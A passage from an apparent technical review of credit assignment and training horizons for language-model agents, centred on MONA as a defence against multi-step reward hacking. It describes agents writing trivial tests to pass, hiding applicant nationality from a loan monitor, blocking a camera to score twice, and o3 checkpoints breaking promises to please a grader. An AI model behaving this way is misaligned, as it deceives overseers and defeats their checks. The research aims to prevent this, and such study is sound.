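Asking a model to choose between money now and money later is a poor test of whether an agent plans short-sightedly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses such choices because they separate time preference from effort and planning, but this separation also means they can't show how an agent plans. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' answers did not vary consistently with the delay and the size of the reward.

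#### Checking what the training signal favours

The agent's choices show whether there is a problem, and the training signal helps to find its cause. Developers can force each option 100 times and calculate the returns with the same code that training uses. With an undiscounted outcome reward, the diagnostic's average return should be 0.20 higher than the quick patch's at every delay, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the quick patch has the higher return, developers can recalculate the returns without step rewards, and then with γ = 1. The change that puts the diagnostic ahead identifies the cause.

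If the returns already favour the diagnostic, developers should also compare the advantages, because a low λ with a poor critic can weaken the signal even when the objective is right. They can then replace the waiting turns with real decisions that affect both options equally. These decisions add noise to an undiscounted outcome score, whereas waiting adds almost none. If a trained agent chooses badly only when the delay contains decisions, the cause is probably noisy credit. The agent may also have lost track of earlier information, which developers can test by repeating that information just before the agent needs it.

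### Matching the result to a correction

| Test result | Likely cause | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switches to the quick patch at a particular delay, and setting γ to 1 reverses the returns | Discounted objective | Set γ to 1 and retrain |
| The returns favour the diagnostic, but updates from separate batches disagree | Noisy credit | Run more episodes from the choice, or use finer credit |
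| Removing step rewards reverses the returns | Payment for local progress | Remove the rewards or use a potential |
| The base model already prefers the quick patch at every delay | Inherited habit | Train on demonstrations or forced trials of the diagnostic |
| The agent writes that the diagnostic is better but submits the quick patch | Knowing-doing gap, often inherited | Train from states where the agent must act on the finding |

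With a γ of 0.95, the switch in the first row should occur at a delay of about six turns. A turn limit in training can cause a similar switch, so developers should check both settings.

To correct inherited short-sighted habits, an agent needs experience of the alternative. Schmied and colleagues found that imitating 32,000 episodes of the UCB algorithm brought a small model close to that algorithm's performance. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) studies small vision models that often stopped searching too early, a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning did not fix. When the agent gives a wrong answer in training, the paper's method deletes its last attempt, adds a prompt to keep exploring and forces another tool call.

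Encouraging an agent to explore won't help if it already tries to but does it badly. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces and acted on the intention, but their choices gave them little new information. Such an agent is likely to benefit more from a tool that ranks its options by how much it could learn from them.

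To train an agent to act on what it knows, Bansal and colleagues restored saved business simulations to a morning in the last month and had Qwen3.8-27B continue each one four times. A continuation received a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. On a business it had not seen, the trained model withdrew customer protection 1.0 times per run, down from 5.8 before training. The share of its reasoning in which it recognised the effects of empty shelves barely changed, from 84.7 to 85.6 per cent, so the model had mainly become more consistent in its actions. Profit rose by $1,489, but the gain is uncertain because its standard error was $1,133.

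A check that reports only failure can be made more useful by saying what failed. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request, which raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 per cent. One round of feedback that named the failing test helped about as much as three rounds that reported only failure.

Corrections can also go too far. In *STOCKTAKE*, a supply-chain simulation (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), the two worst-performing models ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had diagnosed a problem, apparently because they spent more on preventing shortages than the shortages would have cost. The model that Bansal and colleagues trained had a similar fault. It spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases to protect its customers, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190. Developers should judge a correction by the final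 outcome after costs, because an agent can become more cautious without getting better results.

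## Limiting the horizon on purpose to prevent reward hacking

When earlier turns receive credit for the final outcome, the agent learns to use them to prepare for later success. If the final score can be wrong, the agent can also learn to use them to set up a high score it doesn't deserve. Some safety researchers therefore want to stop giving earlier turns credit for later rewards. They train the agent on a short-sighted objective and rely on an overseer to judge whether each action is likely to help in the long run.

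### How an early turn can prepare a later hack

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would earn the reward alone. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, because an early action can make the evaluation of a later one unreliable.

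Suppose the repair agent gets a bug report without a failing test. It writes a test in its first turn, and the episode earns 1 if the final code passes that test. In this example, with invented numbers, the agent passes 60 per cent of the time with a thorough test and always with a trivial one. An overseer, either a person or a model, also gives each of the first four turns a small reward. The overseer mainly checks that the test is correct and gives only a little extra for thoroughness.

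| Turn | What the agent does | Average reward, thorough test | Average reward, trivial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the test | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Finds the bug | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Edits the code | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Submits | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| | **Return from the first turn** | **1.15** | **1.50** |

Ordinary training favours the trivial test by 0.35, because that test adds 0.40 to the expected outcome, while the overseer's preference for the thorough test is worth only 0.05.

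### MONA's objective

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. With ordinary returns, training looks for the action aₜ that maximises

E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

With MONA, it looks for the action that maximises

E[ rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ ]

Here rᴵₜ is the immediate reward, and rᴬₜ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Training works as follows:

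1. The agent runs a complete episode as usual.
2. The overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be, without using what happened afterwards.
3. A program cuts the episode into one-turn episodes and gives each its immediate reward plus its approval.
4. A standard policy-gradient algorithm trains on the pieces.

In generalized advantage estimation, this means setting γ to 0, so the advantage becomes rₜ − V(sₜ) and λ has no effect. Developers who use GRPO have to cut the episode before comparing scores, because a single score per episode would apply the final outcome to every turn.

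In the repair example, MONA rewards the thorough test with 0.20 and the trivial one with 0.15, however much the trivial test helps in the last turn. If the overseer had scored both tests equally, training would not have favoured either. The overseer therefore doesn't have to recognise the trivial test as a hack, as long as it doesn't rate that test higher.

The second and third turns receive the same approval because the two files looked equally promising before the agent opened them. Most methods for dividing credit for the outcome among turns would give the third turn more, since they use what the agent found.

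#### Choosing the size of a step

If the horizon ends after every turn, passing the tests in the fifth turn reinforces the submission but not the earlier edit that made the tests pass. Developers could instead treat writing the test as one step and the other four turns as another. The outcome would then reinforce finding the bug and editing the code, but not the choice of test. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

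The paper also describes a version that counts rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and uses approval for everything after that. Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning has a similar form, but its purpose is faster learning. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely, though there are exceptions. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

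#### How good the agent can become

An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval equals the expected value of the next state if an expert took over from there. The immediate reward plus the approval is then the expert's Q-value, so the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert made every later decision. By the policy improvement theorem, the agent's expected return from every state is at least as high as the expert's, and the agent is optimal if the expert is.

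These guarantees apply to the reward used to calculate the values. If that reward is the flawed score, the trivial test would get a perfect approval value of 1.00 and the thorough one 0.60, and the short-sighted agent would learn the hack. A short horizon protects against hacking only if the approval reflects what the overseer wants rather than the expected score.

### Experiments with the same rewards and different horizons

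Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards at every step and differed only in how far back a reward could be credited to earlier steps.

The first environment resembles the modified repair task. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not coverage. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, and code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA agents had lower measured scores but did better on high-quality tests kept out of training. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe this affected exploration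 and learning in subtle ways.

In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the synthetic data, the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and the nationality every time. With a reward of 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

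Agents given ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet incurred almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply, so their summaries must have conveyed the nationality in a way the monitor missed. MONA agents scored close to the limit for agents that don't use nationality, and the same change did not affect their scores.

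The monitor's penalty may not explain why the agent concealed nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suggest the model already tended not to mention it before training.

They also tested whether the hack depended on both steps by giving the agent's summaries to a separate, fixed model. Early in ordinary training, that model's decisions scored nearly as well as the agent's. Later, the agent's decisions scored clearly better, which suggests that its two steps had adapted to each other.

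The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer episodes. The agent's task is to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. Agents with a one-step horizon and good approval did the task as intended, while those with long horizons learned to block the camera. When approval was noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

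The researchers also tested an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training. MONA training removed this behavior, so the method can correct an agent that already uses the hack as well as steer one away from discovering it.

An experiment with two agents bidding in a series of auctions was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents tried collusion and then settled on honest bidding, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The evidence on MONA therefore comes from language models in two-step episodes and from longer episodes in a grid of sixteen cells.

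### When outcomes leak into the approval

Approval stops protecting against reward hacking if it depends on what the agent achieves. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result. The agent was still trained on each step using only that step's reward, but it again used nationality, this time by influencing the frozen model.

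This rules out many of the signals that make credit assignment more accurate. VinePPO's continuations, for example, measure how often the agent succeeds from a state under the flawed score, so they would give the trivial test a high value. The table lists ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe according to Farquhar and colleagues.

| Source of the approval | What training can still reinforce |
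|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of the action's usefulness to the agent | Plans that the overseer can recognise as good |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't understand |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | Hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
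| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Hacks that work in the simulation |
| The real outcome | Everything that ordinary training can reinforce |

Outcomes can also gradually re-enter the reward when developers revise the approval after seeing which episodes scored well. Suppose they replace each approval in the repair example with a weighted average of the old approval and the measured pass rate. If the pass rate's weight exceeds about 11 per cent, the trivial test gets higher approval than the thorough one. At 20 per cent, the trivial test gets 0.32 and the thorough test 0.28. Revising approval is less risky when developers base the revisions on a check that the agent can't influence, such as tests written by someone else.

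### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could calculate approval from a policy that did the task correctly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined approval from a trained model instead. The table compares the best of these runs with the original PPO results, which Heath took from the data released with MONA and did not rerun at full length.

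| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training could improve the agent or bring the hacking back.

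The learned overseer also needed training data with labelled examples of the hack, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. It needed them because its approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking.

### The older case for supervising the process

The idea of judging steps instead of results predates MONA. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for it in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. They gave two reasons. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. Second, where outcomes are available, manipulating the measurement may be easier for a capable system than doing the work.

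One alternative to scoring final outcomes is to divide a long task into short ones that people can understand and judge separately. For example, to find out whether a food supplement works, a system would search for studies, check each one for randomisation and bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People would trust the answer because each part was sound, much as engineers expected a space telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan.

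The main obstacle, according to the essay, is that training a whole system on its final results can almost always improve any single measure of performance, but gradually changes the parts until nobody can interpret them separately. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Developers of today's agents face the same temptation to train on outcomes whenever doing so raises a benchmark score.

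In the same year, Uesato and colleagues proposed feedback on individual steps in solving math word problems. Such feedback alone doesn't prevent multi-step hacking. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments also received step rewards, but they still learned to hack because the outcome reinforced their early steps too. The safety argument therefore depends on both scoring each step and withholding credit for the outcome.

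### What MONA gives up and what it leaves open

The agent can learn only plans that the overseer recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake and later judged it brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it in advance. If the repair agent proposed an unfamiliar redesign that would fix the bug, MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer could see why it might work.

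Limiting the horizon makes sense when the outcome measure is unreliable and a disguised failure would be harmful. When the score comes from a trusted test suite that the agent can't alter, cutting off credit from later outcomes discards useful information for little benefit. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA, their method for limiting the horizon, probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

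MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the approval. The paper proves that an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore still learn to describe a poor action persuasively or to tell users what they want to hear. In the programming task, it could also, in a single step, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Making steps larger to improve performance makes more of these hacks possible.

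A short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A language model may have learned to plan before reinforcement learning begins, and it may pursue a multi-step hack that its training never rewarded. Richard Ngo raised a related objection to short-sighted training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive for such hacks but doesn't rule them out.

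### What outcome training teaches, according to work from 2026

The experiments above concern reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in an unintended way. A model can also become a reward-seeker, which reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that either can occur without the other. A game-playing agent can exploit a flaw with no concept of reward, and a reward-seeking agent may solve a task honestly because it expects a grader to catch cheating.

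In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They did not put these claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

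Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, programming style preferences also followed the grader more closely as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little over training. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions just absorbed the documents more thoroughly.

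The results support the concern that training on scores can teach a model to pursue the scorer's approval. They don't show that long episodes cause this, because the saved versions differ in how much training they received, and none was trained with a shorter horizon. MONA might not prevent the problem, because its overseer is also a grader, and a model can learn to seek that grader's approval one step at a time.

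The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One failed replication on another model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all outcome training has this effect.

#### Which traits spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a simple formula for how fast GRPO strengthens a behaviour. In each batch, the behaviour's log-weight rises by

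κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is its average advantage. A hack that appears in 1 per cent of attempts with an advantage of 2 therefore gets the same push as a habit that appears in 10 per cent with an advantage of 0.2. A behaviour that never appears gets none.

The horizon can change Ā in this formula. In the repair example, the trivial test has a positive advantage over the thorough one under ordinary returns and a negative one under MONA. Ordinary training would therefore make the trivial test more common, starting from a few early attempts, while MONA would make it rarer. A hack that fits into one step keeps its advantage under both.

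Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, is a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report confirming the framework in experiments on different training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help show whether a long horizon makes particular traits more common, but the framework alone doesn't imply that it does.

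*Physics of RL* analyses a toy model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently diverse training even if it is very rare at first.

This hypothesis is about the variety of training tasks, not the length of episodes, so it applies to single-answer training as well as to agents. An agent trained with MONA on many kinds of task could face the same pressure, because every task would share the overseer's approval as a reward. To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and step rewards, let credit pass between turns in only one, and measure both with the method of Højmark and colleagues.

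## Checking that the credit signal did the work

Training results can improve after developers add a credit signal even if the signal identifies useful turns no better than chance. The new run may have used more computation, used different normalisation or started from a lucky random seed. Developers can compare the signal's scores with the measured effects of individual turns, and they can repeat the training with signals that carry no information.

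### What it means for a turn to deserve credit

A turn deserves credit only relative to something else the agent could have done. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected outcome between the action taken, a, and a stated alternative, a′. Both start from the same state s, and the same policy π makes every later decision:

credit = E[ R | s, a, then π ] − E[ R | s, a′, then π ]

The turn limit, the checker and the treatment of randomness must also match. Changing any of them changes the quantity being measured.

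Suppose the repair agent passes the tests 60 per cent of the time after finding the bug in its third turn, and 25 per cent of the time when that turn is resampled from its policy. The credit for the turn is the difference, 0.35, which is the same as its shaping reward in the earlier example. This version of credit is the advantage, since the baseline is whatever the agent would normally do.

When the agent's action is resampled, the new action sometimes finds the bug again. If that happens a fifth of the time, the other actions succeed only about 16 per cent of the time, and the original action's credit measured against them is 0.44. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains code-repair agents with this measure, which excludes the original action from the baseline. Measuring credit against all the resampled actions, including repeats, is also correct, but it compares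 the original action with what the agent does on average.

### What restored states and text logs can show

Zhang proves that comparing actions from a restored state identifies this difference. If both branches start from the same state and share everything that follows, the average difference in their outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the credit. Text logs can leave even the sign of the credit unknown, however many episodes they contain.

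In Zhang's counterexample, the agent takes action A when a coin flip gives 0 and action B when it gives 1, and every logged episode passes. The log omits the coin flip, as it might omit part of a long tool output. The last two columns show two worlds that would produce exactly this log.

| Hidden coin | Logged action | Logged outcome | Other action, first world | Other action, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
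| 0 | A | Pass | B would pass | B would fail |
| 1 | B | Pass | A would fail | A would pass |

In the first world, B always passes and A passes half the time, so choosing B over A raises the pass rate by 1/2. In the second, A always passes and B passes half the time, so the same choice lowers the pass rate by 1/2. More logs can't distinguish the two worlds because neither world's logs ever show the other action. Restoring the state, including the coin, and trying both actions distinguishes them in a few runs.

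Credit computed from logs can also depend on an arbitrary choice in the software. *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examines a method that rewards tool calls by matching them to a reference solution. In 93 of 495 episodes with several calls, at least one call's reward differed by 0.10 or more between equally good matchings. The total reward was the same for each matching, so the objective did not favour any of them.

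Zhang sorts the evidence for credit into four kinds. The strongest comes from restored states. Comparisons of logged actions come next, but they are causal only if nothing hidden influenced both the choice and the outcome and either action could have been chosen. The other two kinds are model-simulated alternatives and predictions such as a judge's labels or the likelihood of a reference answer. A prediction can be useful in training without measuring what the turn caused. Li, for example, calls averaging over all continuations "hopeless" for long interactions and treats AgentOPSD's belief as a relative level of support, not a calibrated probability of success.

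### Replacing the third turn

To measure the credit for finding the bug, the developers of the repair agent would proceed as follows:

1. Save the container and the conversation before the third turn.
2. In one branch, repeat the original action. In the other, draw a new third turn from the policy.
3. Let the same saved version of the agent finish both branches, with the same turn limit and tests.
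4. Repeat both branches many times and compare the pass rates.

The number of independent runs needed in each branch is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With pass rates of 0.60 and 0.25, n is 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.1225 ≈ 27.4, so each branch needs 28 runs. At three turns each, the 56 runs take 168 turns, about as many as 34 complete episodes.

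These runs can show that the turn helped, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. A measured gap of 0.35 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.11 to 0.59, and narrowing it to 0.05 either side would take about 660 runs per branch. Small effects also take many runs to detect, about 1,250 per branch if opening the irrelevant file lowers the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.25.

A single pair of runs is very unreliable. With the same pass rates of 0.60 and 0.25, it favours the original turn 45 per cent of the time, favours the alternative 10 per cent of the time and ends in a tie otherwise. Li, Wang and colleagues still train on single pairs, at up to four decisions per episode. That can work because the errors average out over thousands of updates, but the credit for any one turn is too unreliable to interpret.

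#### Sharing the luck between branches

Much of the noise comes from later decisions that have nothing to do with the turn under test. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel et al., 2026) reduces it by using the same random numbers in both branches. A language model can sample a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. The method reuses the original episode's random numbers at the matching places in the later turns of the alternative branch. If the replaced turn made no difference to what follows, the later choices and the final result are usually the same in both branches.

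Suppose that, with shared noise, opening the irrelevant file turns a pass into a failure in 7 per cent of pairs and a failure into a pass in 2 per cent. The gap is still 0.05, but detecting it takes about 275 pairs instead of 1,250 independent ones. Surio and colleagues found in experiments with search agents that sharing the noise cut the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent. A large reduction in the number of pairs requires tools that return the same result for the same request. Unreliable tools bring back some of the noise but don't bias the estimate.

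#### Errors in the replay itself

Developers should rerun the original branch as well as the alternative. The recorded repair episode passed, so its outcome is 1. If they replace only the second turn, which opened an irrelevant file, with another useless one and rerun from there, the agent passes about 25 per cent of the time, so opening the file appears to deserve a credit of 0.75. That difference comes from resampling the third turn, where the agent may now miss the bug.

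*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem in a tool for finding which step caused a failure. The tool redraws each step in turn and picks the latest one where redrawing clearly changes the outcome. Asking a language model to read the transcript instead takes less computation but is much less reliable. Shah cites one benchmark on which the best such attempts named the responsible step about 14 per cent of the time.

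Restoring the container does not restore the model's internal state. Most methods rebuild that state by feeding the earlier text back in, which can change the model's calculations slightly. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on school arithmetic by replacing single tokens at points where the model was nearly undecided. Even identical replays that used the same random seeds and the model's saved internal state disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 9 to 23 per cent of cases. Feeding the text back in instead raised the disagreement by a further 14 to 28 percentage points.

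Most of these changes were between zero and a small credit, not reversals, and they averaged out to about zero. They therefore matter little for an average over many turns, but they matter a lot when developers select a few "critical" turns. The disagreement disappeared when Matteson used software whose calculations don't depend on which other requests the server is processing. Without such software, developers need to apply the repeated-branch check that Zhang recommends for environments to the model too.

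Environments also vary between runs. Li, Wang and colleagues ran each candidate training task three times and kept the 3,472 that behaved consistently, so their results provide little evidence about tasks with unreliable tests.

#### A card for stating the claim

Zhang proposes that each paper state its credit claim on a short card with six fields. For the repair experiment, the card might read:

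| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | The third turn, compared with a fresh draw from the policy |
| State | The container and the full conversation before the third turn |
| Source of the alternative outcome | Real reruns in a restored container, with the text fed back into the model |
| What happens afterwards | The same saved agent, turn limit and tests, with independent random draws |
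| Support and uncertainty | Both actions possible under the policy; 28 runs per branch and a 95 per cent interval |
| Use in training | Added to the advantage of the third turn |

The card makes mismatches visible, such as when a method is presented as measuring what a turn caused but relies on a judge's opinion. Zhang acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the card improves papers or reviews.

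### Controls for the whole training run

Accurate credit for individual turns doesn't guarantee a better agent. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward based on continuations from partial solutions to mathematics problems. They compared the direction of the reward's update with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84. Yet when they gave the reward a large weight, the trained model scored 12.4 points lower than one trained on outcomes alone. Showing that a credit signal improves training therefore requires training runs, with the following controls.

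#### The same number of episodes and the same computation

Matching only the number of updates favours methods that use a lot of computation per update. In Singh and colleagues' test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the continuation reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of the generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead of the continuation reward. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points ahead.

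That result comes from small models writing single answers, and experiments with agents can show the opposite. On SWE-bench Verified, Li, Wang and colleagues' method scored 41.7 per cent and GRPO 36.4 per cent, but their method used 321 GPU-hours and GRPO 188. When they extended GRPO to the same training time, it reached only 36.7 per cent. Surio and colleagues gave GRPO twice its usual tokens, which raised a 3-billion-parameter search agent's average score from 37.4 to 38.1 per cent. Their method reached 42.7 per cent with 1.7 times the usual tokens.

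The baseline should also get the same tuning as the new method. Singh and colleagues found that choosing training problems of medium difficulty improved a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but doubling GRPO's learning rate improved it by about as much.

#### Several seeds

The success rates of the three baseline runs in Wang's ALFWorld experiments had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. If that is typical, detecting a 5-point gain with 80 per cent probability takes roughly

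2 · 7.85 · 4.1² / 5² ≈ 10.6

or 11 runs per method. Three runs per method, the minimum in Zhang's reporting checklist, would reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more. Part of the spread may come from the evaluation, since a score on 140 games has a standard error of up to 4.2 points by itself. More test games would then help as much as more training runs, and cost less.

Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. For each seed, Singh and colleagues gave the methods they compared the same problems and evaluation samples, then analysed the differences. They still needed 60 seeds to estimate a gain of 0.8 points with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1.

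#### A random signal of equal variance, then a shuffled one

To measure how much of a gain comes from adding variation to the updates, developers replace each turn's reward with a random number that has the same mean and variance as the real rewards. For potential-based shaping, it is better to give each state a random potential, with zero at the end, so that the control also leaves the objective unchanged. This control matters because random text did as well as correct predictions in Wang's placebo runs.

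A shuffled signal keeps the real values but moves them to random turns of the same episode. The episode's total is unchanged, so the signal can still separate good episodes from bad ones. If a shuffled signal beats a random one, this information about whole episodes is probably the reason. We can conclude that it matters which turns get the credit only if the real signal beats the shuffled one.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, ran this test on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model in three ways, each for one update on the same episodes. The first gave the episode's advantage to every turn, the second moved it to the turns where the database showed progress, and the third moved it to random turns. On held-out tasks, the first scored 0.563 on the paper's measure of partial success, the second 0.510 and the third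 0.513. Before this training, the model scored 0.522.

Progress-based credit was therefore no better than random placement, and both were worse than not dividing credit. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues explain that the database changes only when the agent makes its final edit, while success requires five to eight tool calls, most of which only look things up. Similarly, a repair agent credited only for changing the code would get nothing for reading the test or finding the bug. The pattern recurred on a second tool-use benchmark over eight seeds. Each comparison covers a single update, so it doesn't show how the methods compare after a full training run.

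Other signals pass the test, as GACA's weights did on ALFWorld.

#### The same normalisation with no signal

A new method often changes the normalisation as well as the reward. Wang's agent, trained with the prediction reward and without dividing by the standard deviation, beat the usual baseline by 10 points. But it finished 5 points behind an agent trained with the same normalisation and no prediction reward, so the change in normalisation can explain the whole gain. The control run should therefore remove only the credit signal and keep the new method's normalisation, clipping, filters and extra passes over the data.

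#### Final evaluation on the outcome reward alone

The final comparison should count only task success on tasks and tests that the agent did not see in training. It should not use any reference answers, skills or judges that were used to assign credit. Developers should also decide in advance which saved version to evaluate, because choosing the best of many favours the method with the noisiest scores.

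Differences between answer checkers can also distort comparisons between runs. Singh and colleagues first used a checker that also accepted answers outside the required box, and their models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker removed this drift without lowering accuracy. If one run uses a lenient checker and another uses a strict one, a change in format could be mistaken for a change in skill.

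### How often papers report these controls

Zhang audited the full text of 42 papers that propose credit-assignment methods for language models, 15 on reasoning and 27 on agents or groups of agents.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison method | 40 |
| The same model, data and budget for both | 19 in full, 21 in part, 2 not applicable |
| A test that removes or changes the credit component | 39 |
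| The extra cost of assigning credit, as a number | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Most of the remaining 11 papers repeated only the evaluation, which can't show how much the result depends on the training seed. Of the 15 papers on reasoning, 1 repeated training, compared with 9 of the 27 others. The audit did not record whether papers tested random or shuffled signals, so it can't show how common those controls are. The 39 component tests don't replace these controls, because removing a signal shows that something in it helped but not that the credit was accurate.

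Of the 42 papers, 32 offer no evidence from repeated training. That doesn't mean their methods fail, and the 42 papers are not a random sample. If results vary as much as they did in Wang's baseline runs, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than 5.8 points about a third of the time. GiGPO's 13.9-point lead over GRPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model is hard to explain by such variation, but BEACON's 5.3-point lead over GiGPO could easily be due to it. Many of the differences between rival credit methods are about 5.3 points or smaller.

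Large gains over GRPO are more credible than rankings among the methods that beat it, but neither shows by itself that the right turns received the credit. A developer who can do only a few extra runs should use them to test GRPO with an equal budget and a shuffled version of the signal, both with the same seeds as the method under test.
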